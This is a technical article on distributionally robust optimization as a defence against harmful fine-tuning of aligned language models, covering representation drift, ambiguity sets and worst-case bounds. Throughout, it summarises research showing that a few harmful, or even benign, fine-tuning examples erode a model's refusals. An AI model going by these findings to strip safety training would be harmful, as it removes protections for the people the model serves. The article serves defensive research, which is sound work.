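# Distributionally robust optimization and training models to resist later representation drift

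## Fine-tuning, representation drift and distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method from operations research and statistics for making decisions when the relevant probabilities are uncertain. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of how bad the model's outputs are, on one distribution of examples. DRO looks for the model that does best under the worst distribution in a chosen set. In recent years, researchers have applied this kind of worst-case training to large language models. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals can weaken when someone else trains it further on other data. Training the model in advance against worst-case changes might limit that damage.

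### Two stages of training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, including harmful passages. In the alignment stage, the developer then trains it to behave safely. The simplest method is to train the model to give safe answers to harmful prompts. Other methods use people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Downstream fine-tuning comes afterwards, such as when a hospital trains the model on its own paperwork through the developer's fine-tuning service, or a programmer downloads the weights and trains them at home.

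Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe this sequence as the standard pipeline of fine-tuning services. They say providers seldom repeat the safety training at the end because doing so for every customer takes too much computing and may erase some of what the customer wanted the model to learn. A defence inside the alignment stage avoids both problems, since the provider applies it once, before customers fine-tune the model. But the provider then has to prepare the model for data that nobody has uploaded yet.

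Small amounts of fine-tuning data can do a lot of harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets with no harmful content also made models less safe, though to a lesser degree. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful might make it less harmless.

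Later work favours something closer to the second explanation. *DataShield* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's perception of harm intact and raises its general readiness to comply. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how often models gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and found a rise from near 0% to as much as 85.7% after only 100 benign examples. Inside one of the damaged models the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without any change to the weights, which would be hard to explain if the model had forgotten what harm is. (Other accounts start from the curvature of the loss around the aligned weights.)

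The effect of benign data varies a good deal between experiments. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that clean data alone did not break alignment on any of the three datasets they tried. They trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the full weights, which may explain part of the disagreement, since Guo and colleagues found that LoRA softens the early collapse. The low learning rate may explain more. Huang and Hu's survey used the same rate, chosen partly because it kept fine-tuning from raising harmfulness much. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in their own tests that purely benign samples can compromise safety-trained models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) extends the finding to guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other systems. Benign fine-tuning raised the share of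 successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. It seems safest to treat benign fine-tuning as a real risk whose size depends on the model and the training recipe.

Most of the experiments on defences use two measures. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a separate classifier, called a moderation model, labels as unsafe. Fine-tune accuracy is accuracy on the task the downstream user fine-tuned the model for, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A defence needs both a low harmful score and high fine-tune accuracy, since a model that refused everything would have a harmful score of zero but be useless.

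Fine-tuning can make a model more harmful without lowering its task accuracy, so the customer may get no warning. When Huang and colleagues raised the harmful share of the fine-tuning data from zero to 20%, the harmful score of a conventionally aligned Llama2-7B model rose from 48.6 to 60.0, while its accuracy on film reviews was 94.2% in both cases. The harmful score was already high on clean data, so these figures describe a weakly aligned research model and are poor evidence of the absolute risk of a commercial one. Figures from separate papers are also rarely directly comparable, because the test prompts and judges differ.

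### Hidden representations and how to measure their drift

A language model is a stack of layers. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. This vector is called a hidden representation, hidden embedding, hidden state or activation. The vector from the last layer, $h$, determines the output. The score of a candidate token *t* is the inner product $h^\top w_t$, where $w_t$ is a fixed vector belonging to that token (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Anchor*). If fine-tuning moves $h$ far enough in the wrong direction, a token that begins a compliant answer scores higher than the token that begins a refusal.

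Representation drift is the change in these vectors, for the same inputs, between the model before and the model after downstream fine-tuning. For a layer $\ell$ and a prompt $x$, the usual measure is the L2 or Euclidean distance

$$d_\ell(x)=\left\|h_\ell^{\text{after}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{before}}(x)\right\|_2 .$$

Huang and colleagues ran the same alignment prompts through both models and measured drift as the Euclidean distance between their outputs at each attention layer (the part of the model that combines information across tokens). For example, a two-number vector that moves from (3, 1) to (6, 5) has drifted by 5. If the prompts differed, the distance would also include the effect of the change in text.

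A little algebra shows where the drift at one layer comes from. Suppose the layer multiplies its input $e$ by a weight matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$. The earlier layers have changed as well, so the layer now receives $e'$ where it used to receive $e$. Its output moves by

$$(W+\Delta W)e'-We = W(e'-e)+\Delta W e' .$$

The term $W(e'-e)$ is drift passed on from earlier layers. The term $\Delta W e'$ is the per-layer shift, the drift that this layer's own weight change adds.

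L2 distance is only one way to measure drift. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses cosine distance, which measures changes in a vector's direction and ignores its length. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) averages the vectors of all prompts, then takes the L2 distance between the two averages. Opposite movements cancel in an average, so this distance can be near zero even when the vectors of individual prompts have moved far. This is a serious drawback for a safety bound, because failing to refuse even one harmful prompt is a safety failure.

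Although drift is used often, it is not settled how closely it tracks harm. In the *Vaccine* experiments, drift and the harmful score both rose as the share of harmful data grew. Huang and colleagues conjectured that drift caused the higher score, but the additional harmful data could have caused both. Lu and colleagues tested the link by training a model on harmful examples while limiting drift. The model still became harmful, with less drift than ordinary harmless training produces. The direction of drift evidently matters as well as its size. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes one possibility, that the representations of harmful prompts move out of the region of the vector space on which refusal depends.

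### What DRO minimises

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $z$ for an example and $\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss under the distribution $\hat P$ of the training examples:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P}\,[\ell(\theta;z)] .$$

DRO puts a maximum inside the minimum:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;z)] .$$

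The set $\mathcal U$ of distributions is the ambiguity set. For a fixed model, the inner maximum is its robust value, the model's largest loss over the distributions in the set. Very often $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution within some radius $\rho$ of $\hat P$. When $\rho=0$, the problem reduces to ordinary training. At the other extreme, $\mathcal U$ contains every possible distribution. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that such a set ignores all information about probabilities and guards only against the worst outcome.

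Suppose 90% of the prompts in a dataset are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the common type and 0.9 on the rare type, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the ambiguity set allows the rare type to grow to 30%, the worst case for model A is the full 30%, and its robust value is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. Model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.4, which give it a higher average loss than model A (0.22) but a lower robust value (0.26).

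| Share of the rare type | Model A (losses 0.1 and 0.9) | Model B (losses 0.2 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training picks A and DRO picks B. The protection costs 0.04 of average loss if the mix never changes.

### Distances between distributions

In this example, one percentage describes the whole ambiguity set. Real data need a more general way to specify how far a distribution may move, and three ways are common.

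The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new distribution $Q$ from a reference $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_z Q(z)\,\log\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)} .$$

The KL divergence for the move from a 90/10 mix to a 70/30 mix is about 0.154, so a KL radius of 0.154 sets the same limit as the rule that the rare type may grow to 30%. The divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an example that has none under $P$, so a KL ball around a training set can change the weights of its examples but cannot add new ones.

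The Wasserstein distance does allow new examples. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it with two piles of dirt: it is the least cost of turning one pile into the other, when moving a unit of dirt costs the distance it travels. In symbols, the simplest version is

$$W_1(Q,P)=\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\| ,$$

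where the minimum runs over all transport plans $\pi$, that is, all joint distributions whose two halves are $Q$ and $P$. If every vector in a cloud moves by at most 0.5, the new cloud lies within a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 of the old one, wherever the vectors end up.

The third option defines the ambiguity set without using a distance. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide the training data into known groups and include every mixture of those groups in the set. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst-case loss is always the loss of the worst single group, which is 0.9 for model A above and 0.4 for model B. They chose groups because a general ball around the data can contain implausible distributions, and training against those makes a model needlessly pessimistic.

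### What the robust value promises

Suppose the model later meets a distribution $Q^*$. If $Q^*$ lies in $\mathcal U$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q^*}[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;z)] ,$$

because no member of a set exceeds its maximum. This holds for any model and any loss, including a neural network that nobody understands. All the content is in the condition. Kuhn and colleagues attach it to their own guarantee, which applies whenever the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. If the rare type grows to 50% when the set stopped at 30%, model A's loss is 0.50 and its robust value of 0.34 has become irrelevant.

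A DRO model can also perform well on its training data but poorly on new data. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image model to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, in which blond men were rare. With standard settings, their DRO model classified essentially every training image correctly in every group, but its accuracy on new images from its worst group was only 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. A large network can reduce the worst-case training loss to almost zero by fitting every example. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with a similar penalty. A low worst-case training loss is therefore weak evidence by itself of robustness on new data when the model is large enough to memorise the training set.

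### From stock-keeping to language models

Histories of distributionally robust optimization usually begin with Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, the present name goes back to Delage and Ye. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), the older phrase "distributional robustness" comes from statistics, where Peter Huber used it for methods that withstand outliers. Early ambiguity sets fixed a few moments, such as the mean, and so included very different distributions. In the 2010s researchers turned to balls around the observed data, with a radius that can shrink as data accumulate. This form suited machine learning, where it is closely related to existing practices such as penalising large weights and training on deliberately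 perturbed inputs.

Later work applied DRO to language models. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, added an ambiguity set to training from human feedback and gained 4.4 percentage points on the mathematics test MATH-500. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) formulates a DRO version of preference training, with a radius around the observed preferences, and warns that "robustness to represented shifts is not universal alignment". Two defences against downstream fine-tuning use related worst-case ideas at the alignment stage. *Vaccine* trains against bounded shifts in hidden representations, and *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) groups the safety examples and gives more weight to those that the model forgets first.

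Fine-tuning does not fit the classical setting, in which the decision is fixed and the data then change. Scarf's newsvendor places an order before demand varies, and Sagawa and colleagues finish training a model before the mix of images varies. Downstream fine-tuning changes the model, while the harmful prompts may stay the same, so no set of distributions over prompts contains that change, however large its radius. To get the guarantee, one has to describe the weight change as a movement of something else, with hidden representations the obvious candidate, and then show that real fine-tuning keeps the movement inside the set.

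## Stating what is to be bounded, and deriving the bound

A provider who prepares a model for fine-tuning by strangers would like to have one number before releasing it: the highest value the alignment loss could reach afterwards. The alignment loss is the model's average prediction loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. For prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with safe answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$ it is

$$A(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad \ell(\theta;x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

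The provider can compute $A(\theta)$ for the aligned weights $\theta$. It is harder to bound $A(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ are weights that someone else will later produce from unknown data. The first step is to rewrite the weight change exactly as a change in hidden representations.

### Fine-tuning as a shift at every layer

Let $f_l$ be layer $l$ of the aligned network and $g_l$ the same layer after fine-tuning. Both networks start from the same token vectors $e_0$, which encode a harmful prompt followed by its safe answer. The aligned network computes $e_l=f_l(e_{l-1})$ and the fine-tuned one computes $e'_l=g_l(e'_{l-1})$. In this notation the per-layer shift is

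$$s_l=g_l(e'_{l-1})-f_l(e'_{l-1}).$$

Both terms use the same input, the one that reaches layer $l$ after fine-tuning. Rearranging gives $e'_l=f_l(e'_{l-1})+s_l$.

Now run the aligned network and add $s_1$ to the output of layer 1. The result is $f_1(e_0)+s_1=g_1(e_0)=e'_1$, so layer 2 receives exactly what it would receive in the fine-tuned network. Adding $s_2$ to its output gives $e'_2$, and so on to the top. The old network with these shifts reproduces every hidden representation of the new one. If the final step from hidden vector to token scores has not changed, it reproduces the predictions too. The argument works for weight changes of any size and for layers of any form. (If fine-tuning also changes the token vectors at the input, they need a shift $s_0$ of their own.)

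Robust training of the kind that Huang and colleagues use in *Vaccine* adds an artificial shift $\varepsilon_l$ after each layer and puts a single limit on all of them together, $\|(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_L)\|\le\rho$. Write $\ell_i(\varepsilon)$ for the aligned model's loss on prompt $i$ with shifts $\varepsilon$. Then $\ell_i(0)$ is its ordinary loss, and $\ell_i(s_i)$ is the loss of the fine-tuned model, where $s_i$ collects the shifts that fine-tuning causes on that prompt. The robust value is

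$$R(\rho)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\;\ell_i(\varepsilon).$$

If $\|s_i\|\le\rho$ for every prompt, each $s_i$ is one of the candidates in its maximum, and therefore

$$A(\theta')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(s_i)\;\le\;R(\rho).$$

This is the strongest statement that training against hidden shifts could support. It is stated only in terms of the size of the shifts, not the customer's data or the learning rate. With the Euclidean norm, shifts of 0.1 at each of 32 layers have a combined size of $0.1\sqrt{32}\approx0.57$, so the radius must be at least that large to cover them.

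The maximum must be taken over a separate shift for each prompt. Huang and colleagues write the objective with a single $\varepsilon$ that has no prompt index, which read literally would apply the same shift to every prompt. Fine-tuning shifts different prompts differently, so a set of shared shifts would exclude most real changes.

The result also applies only to fixed text, because the shifts describe how the fine-tuned model processes an existing safe answer. When the model writes its own answer, one different token changes the context for every later token, so the comparison with the aligned model on the same text no longer applies.

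### Why accumulated drift is the wrong thing to measure

Published plots usually show accumulated drift, $e'_l-e_l$, and the bound needs $s_l$. The split into inherited drift and per-layer shift, shown earlier for a single weight matrix, holds for any layer:

$$e'_l-e_l=\big[f_l(e'_{l-1})-f_l(e_{l-1})\big]+s_l .$$

The inherited part, in brackets, is already included in $\ell_i(\varepsilon)$ because the perturbed network passes each shift on to later layers. Adding it separately would count it twice.

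Suppose a network has two layers, and the first multiplies a single number by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3. An input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. One customer's fine-tuning changes the multipliers to 2.1 and 3, while another's changes them to 3 and 2.

| | Outputs after fine-tuning | Accumulated drift | Per-layer shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers 2.1 and 3 | 2.1, then 6.3 | 0.1, then 0.3 | 0.1, then 0 |
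| Multipliers 3 and 2 | 3, then 6 | 1, then 0 | 1, then −3 |

For the first customer, the drift at layer 2 is three times the only shift that fine-tuning introduced. For the second customer, the drift at layer 2 is zero even though the layer has changed a great deal, because the two changes cancel on this input. Drift at a layer can therefore be larger or smaller than the shift there, so a plot of drift cannot show whether the shifts are within the radius.

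Huang and colleagues derive drift for a single layer with a fixed input, in which case drift and shift are the same. Their plots compare the outputs of whole networks, for which the two differ. The plots show less drift after *Vaccine* than after ordinary alignment, which is encouraging, but they don't show whether containment holds.

Measuring $s_l$ takes little extra work. One runs the fine-tuned model, stores the input to each layer, feeds that input to the aligned version of the layer, and subtracts one output from the other. If only drift figures are available, they still give a cruder estimate in the form of an upper bound. If layer $l$ of the aligned model stretches distances by at most a factor $K_l$, and $d_l$ is the drift at layer $l$, then $\|s_l\|\le d_l+K_l d_{l-1}$. For the second customer, the bound is $0+3\times1=3$, which happens to be exact.

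### Weight changes that attention outputs miss

In *Vaccine*, "hidden embedding" means the output of an attention layer. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running sum:

$$u_l=e_{l-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_l(e_{l-1}),\qquad e_l=u_l+\mathrm{MLP}_l(u_l).$$

A shift in the attention output changes $u_l$. Suppose fine-tuning changes the MLP of layer 5. The attention part of layer 6 adds its output to the same running sum as that MLP, and all later computation depends only on this sum. A shift in the attention output of layer 6 can therefore reproduce the full effect of the MLP change on later computation, provided the shift is within the radius.

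The last MLP, the final normalisation step and the output matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into token scores, all come after the last attention part, so no later attention output can shift to reproduce changes to them. A shift in the last attention output might reproduce the effect of changing the last MLP, but nothing guarantees that such a shift exists or is small. For the output matrix, this is generally impossible. Llama2-7B, for example, computes 32,000 token scores from 4,096 numbers, so most changes to the scores do not correspond to any change in the hidden vector.

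How much this matters depends on which weights the customer trains. In the *Vaccine* experiments, the alignment adaptors are on the attention modules. If the fine-tuning adaptors are there too, the last MLP and the output matrix don't change, so the bound misses no shift from them. A customer who trains all the weights of a downloaded model does change both. The bound can cover these changes if we treat the last MLP and the output matrix as further layers with their own shifts, including a shift in the token scores, and add the same shifts in training.

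### How far a refusal can move

A single token decision shows what a radius means in practice. Let $w_r$ be the output vector of a token that begins a refusal and $w_c$ that of a token that begins a compliant answer. The refusal token wins if

$$m=h^\top v>0,\qquad v=w_r-w_c .$$

Suppose the refusal margin $m$ is 3 and the readout $v$ has norm 2. A shift $\delta$ in the hidden vector changes the margin by $\delta^\top v$, which is at least $-2\|\delta\|$. The refusal token therefore stays ahead as long as $\|\delta\|<1.5$.

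A total shift of 1.5 could come from 150 training steps that each move $h$ by 0.01 in the worst direction. If the steps were at right angles to one another, they would add up to only $0.01\sqrt{150}\approx0.12$. A limit on the size of each step therefore bounds the total only loosely unless the directions are known.

Now let fine-tuning change the readout as well, by a vector of norm 0.1, and let $h$ have norm 10. The new margin is at least

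$$3-2\|\delta\|-0.1\,(10+\|\delta\|)=2-2.1\,\|\delta\|,$$

so the guaranteed tolerance falls from 1.5 to about 0.95. (The true tolerance is slightly higher, since the worst directions do not line up perfectly.) The readout change is small beside a readout of norm 2, yet it takes away a third of the margin because it multiplies a long hidden vector. A readout change of norm 0.3 could bring the margin to zero with no hidden shift at all.

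Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, proved bounds of this kind for whole feed-forward classifiers. They allow every weight in a layer to change by up to a fixed amount and track the resulting error through the later layers. In their bound on the loss of margin, the final layer has a separate term, which grows with the size of the last hidden vector, as in the example. For a change in an earlier layer, the bound multiplies the size of that layer's input by the norms of the later weight matrices. They say that errors grow so rapidly through the layers that only small perturbations are usable, and their main tests use a network of four dense layers on images of handwritten digits.

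### Bounding the loss by its steepest slope

The robust value involves a maximum that may be hard to compute. A simpler ceiling needs only a limit on how steeply the loss can rise. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never changes its value by more than $Kd$. Kuhn and colleagues show that for such a loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell]+K\,W_1(Q,P),$$

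where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. The proof rests on the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. According to this theorem, $W_1(Q,P)$ is the largest gap between the expected values under $Q$ and $P$ of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Since $\ell/K$ is such a function, its gap is at most $W_1(Q,P)$, and multiplying by $K$ gives the inequality.

Let $P$ be the distribution of final hidden vectors before fine-tuning, and $Q$ the distribution of the same prompts' vectors afterwards. Pairing each prompt's old vector with its new one is one way to transport $P$ to $Q$, so $W_1(Q,P)$ is at most the average drift. Accumulated drift at the final hidden layer is therefore the right quantity for this bound, provided the output matrix stays fixed.

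The distance also has to keep each vector paired with its own safe answer. If two prompts exchanged hidden vectors, the distribution of vectors would stay the same, but the model would give each prompt the other's answer. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) handles the analogous problem in image classification by treating examples with different labels as infinitely far apart.

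The refusal example shows how loose the slope bound can be. If the model chooses only between the two tokens, its loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.05 when $m=3$. The loss changes by at most 1 per unit of margin, and the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of shift, so $K=2$.

| Largest shift allowed | Exact worst loss | Slope bound with $K=2$ | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
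| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 2.05 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 0.19 |

The last column uses the slope at the starting point in place of the steepest slope anywhere. This estimate is quick to compute, but it is not an upper bound, and here it is too low at every positive radius. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an estimate of this type becomes accurate as the radius shrinks to zero. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, a robustness bound built from such estimates was reliable for small perturbations, but at a larger standard size it was higher for some networks than their measured robustness under an actual attack.

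The slope bound is a true ceiling, but it is looser than the table's exact values, which assume a limit on each prompt separately. A Wasserstein limit applies to the average movement, so an adversary may leave nearly all prompts alone and move a tiny share extremely far. For this loss, doing so comes arbitrarily close to the slope bound. An average limit is weaker protection in general. If a thousand prompts all have the margin above and their root-mean-square shift is 1.0, 444 of them may have moved by 1.5, far enough to lose the refusal, while the rest did not move. Bai and colleagues saw a similar effect in robust image classifiers, whose average accuracy was 57.7% under attacks with a limit on each image and 45.5% when the same limit applied to an average over images.

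For shifts deep inside a network, $K$ has to cover all the layers above, and the easy way to bound it is to multiply their individual constants. If each of 32 layers could stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 430,000, and the resulting bound would be correct but too loose to be useful. This is one reason to prefer the robust value itself when it can be computed.

### Putting a price on movement

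Sinha and colleagues make the maximum easier by replacing the limit on movement with a price. Let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of moving an example from $z_0$ to $z$, such as the squared distance, and let $\gamma\ge0$ be the price per unit of cost. The penalised loss of an example is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_{z}\;\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

Here the adversary may move the example anywhere but pays for the distance. A ceiling follows in two lines. Suppose $Q$ is any distribution that one can reach from the data $\hat P$ at an average cost of at most $\rho$, and pair each example $z_0$ with its moved version $z$. Then

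$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;z)]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(z,z_0)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)]+\gamma\rho .$$

This holds for every price. The duality theorem adds that the best price leaves no gap:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)]\big\}.$$

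A search over all nearby distributions has become a separate search for each example, plus a choice of one number. (In full generality the maxima and minima are suprema and infima.)

Finding the worst perturbation of each example is still hard unless the loss is smooth. If the loss's slope changes gradually and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The penalised loss then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds reliably. Sinha and colleagues prove that for networks with the common ReLU activation, which is not smooth, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A large $\gamma$ also keeps perturbations small, so the provable case covers only small radii. When $\gamma$ is small, they say, their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

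In the refusal example, with movement penalized by squared distance, a penalty weight of 0.5 is just large enough to rule out a second peak. At that weight the adversary moves the hidden vector by only 0.12, and the upper bound is exact at that radius. For a radius of 1.5, meaning an average squared movement of 2.25, the same weight gives a bound of 1.18, while the best weight, about one third, gives 0.81. That weight, however, produces two peaks, one near the original vector and one about 2.8 away. Gradient ascent from the original vector finds only the nearer peak, so it cannot confirm that the farther one is no higher. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed weight may suit some radius without being close to the best for the radius one wants.

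The certificate of Sinha and colleagues extends the ceiling from the training examples to the population $P_0$ they came from. If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\max_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)]+\epsilon_n(t)$$

for all weights, radii and prices at once. The error term $\epsilon_n(t)$ shrinks with the number of examples $n$ and grows with the complexity of the model class. The authors concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they left it out when they plotted their certificate against measured worst-case losses. For a particular test set they offer a version without the error term, which bounds the loss on perturbed copies of those examples only.

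The certificate covers a change in the data that a given model receives. It applies to fine-tuning only if $z$ is a hidden representation and all the later weights stay fixed. The inequality holds for all weights at once, but this does not remove the requirement, because bounding the loss at $\theta'$ uses the penalised loss at $\theta'$, which the provider cannot compute before it has those weights.

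### What a real guarantee requires

These pieces combine into one inequality. Cap the loss so that it lies between 0 and $M$. For each of $N$ held-out harmful prompts, drawn independently from the population of interest, compute a number $\bar R_i$ between 0 and $M$ that the aligned model's capped loss cannot exceed under any shift within the radius. Let $q$ be the share of prompts in that population whose real shifts fall outside it. Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the draw of the held-out prompts,

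$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(\theta';x,y)]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar R_i\;+\;M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}}\;+\;qM .$$

Containment means $q=0$. If the shifts leave the set on 10% of prompts, the ceiling rises by a tenth of the largest possible loss, and if $q$ is unknown there is no ceiling. Robust training does nothing by itself to keep a customer's fine-tuning inside the radius. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a reason for concern with its theory that fine-tuning can start in harmless directions and later bend towards the ones alignment depends on.

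A provider who controls the fine-tuning can keep the weights within a chosen region. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest region in which every model meets a chosen performance requirement. The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. After fine-tuning, they move any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one. The model is then guaranteed to meet the requirement whatever data the customer supplied, but nobody can force a person who has downloaded the weights to move them back.

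The numbers $\bar R_i$ must be upper bounds. An attack that finds a shift with loss 0.5 proves that the worst loss is at least 0.5, but the worst loss could still be 5. The one-step gradient approximation in *Vaccine* doesn't give an upper bound either. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, so that the true output always lies inside the final range. This takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. But the ranges widen with depth, and in a deep network the early layers can end up with almost no freedom to change. Their experiments used a small digit classifier, the last layer of an image network, and text classifiers built on language-model embeddings. None of these comes close to full fine-tuning of a chatbot.

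The square-root term accounts for generalising from sampled to unseen prompts. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for the same purpose. The inequality requires a bounded loss, and prediction loss has no upper limit, so it must be capped. With 500 held-out prompts, a loss capped at 1 and 95% confidence, the term is about 0.055. That is small, but it assumes that later prompts resemble the sample. People trying to misuse a model choose their prompts deliberately, and may use a new style of request unlike anything the provider sampled.

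Finally, the loss has to track harmful behaviour, and the average alignment loss tracks it poorly. Huang and colleagues trained models at several radii, fine-tuned them, and then recorded the alignment loss and the harmful score.

| Radius in training | Alignment loss at the end of fine-tuning | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0437 | 54.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0300 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 0.0075 | 54.4 |
| 2 | 0.0065 | 49.0 |
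| 5 | 0.0071 | 46.2 |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 44.2 |

As the radius increased from 0.01 to 1, the loss fell by more than four fifths and the harmful score did not change. From 2 to 10, the loss rose while the harmful score fell. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, since the loss was measured on the alignment data and the harmful score on unseen instructions. Averaging over tokens could also hide a failure. If the probability of the first token of a 50-token refusal falls from nearly 1 to 0.1 and the other tokens stay certain, the average loss per token rises by only 0.046, although the model now gives that refusal only one time in ten.

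Averaging over prompts has the same weakness. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that an average degradation of at most $\mu$ still allows a share $\alpha$ of prompts to degrade by more than $\tau$ whenever $\alpha\tau<\mu$. In the two-token example, the refusal token stops being the more likely one when the loss reaches 0.69, so about 7% of prompts could fail even with an average loss of 0.05.

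Entesari and Fazlyab respond by limiting the share of bad cases during fine-tuning. In their main experiments, they aim to let at most 5% of safety examples degrade by more than 0.1. A provider working at the alignment stage could similarly count a prompt as 1 if any shift within the radius can overturn the refusal, and 0 otherwise. This loss needs no cap because it already lies between 0 and 1. If a sound method cleared all but 10 of 500 held-out prompts, and containment held, the share of refusals lost after fine-tuning would be at most 7.5% (2% plus 5.5%) with 95% confidence.

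## Choosing the ambiguity set

The bound on the alignment loss assumed a ball of possible shifts around each prompt's hidden representation. A provider could instead put the ball around the model's weights or the alignment data. The provider makes this choice before setting the radius, because some sets exclude the effects of fine-tuning at any radius.

### Reweighting examples or moving them

Suppose a provider has $N$ harmful prompts with hidden vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$, and $\hat P$ gives each of them probability $1/N$. Since a KL ball can only reweight existing examples, each of its members has the form

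$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\,\delta_{h_i},\qquad q_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i q_i=1,$$

where $\delta_{h_i}$ is the distribution with all its probability at $h_i$. The average loss under $Q$ therefore never exceeds the largest loss among the original vectors.

Suppose every prompt has a loss of 0.05, as in the two-token refusal example. The robust value over a KL ball is then 0.05 at any radius, even though a shift of 1.5 in the hidden representation can raise the loss to 0.69.

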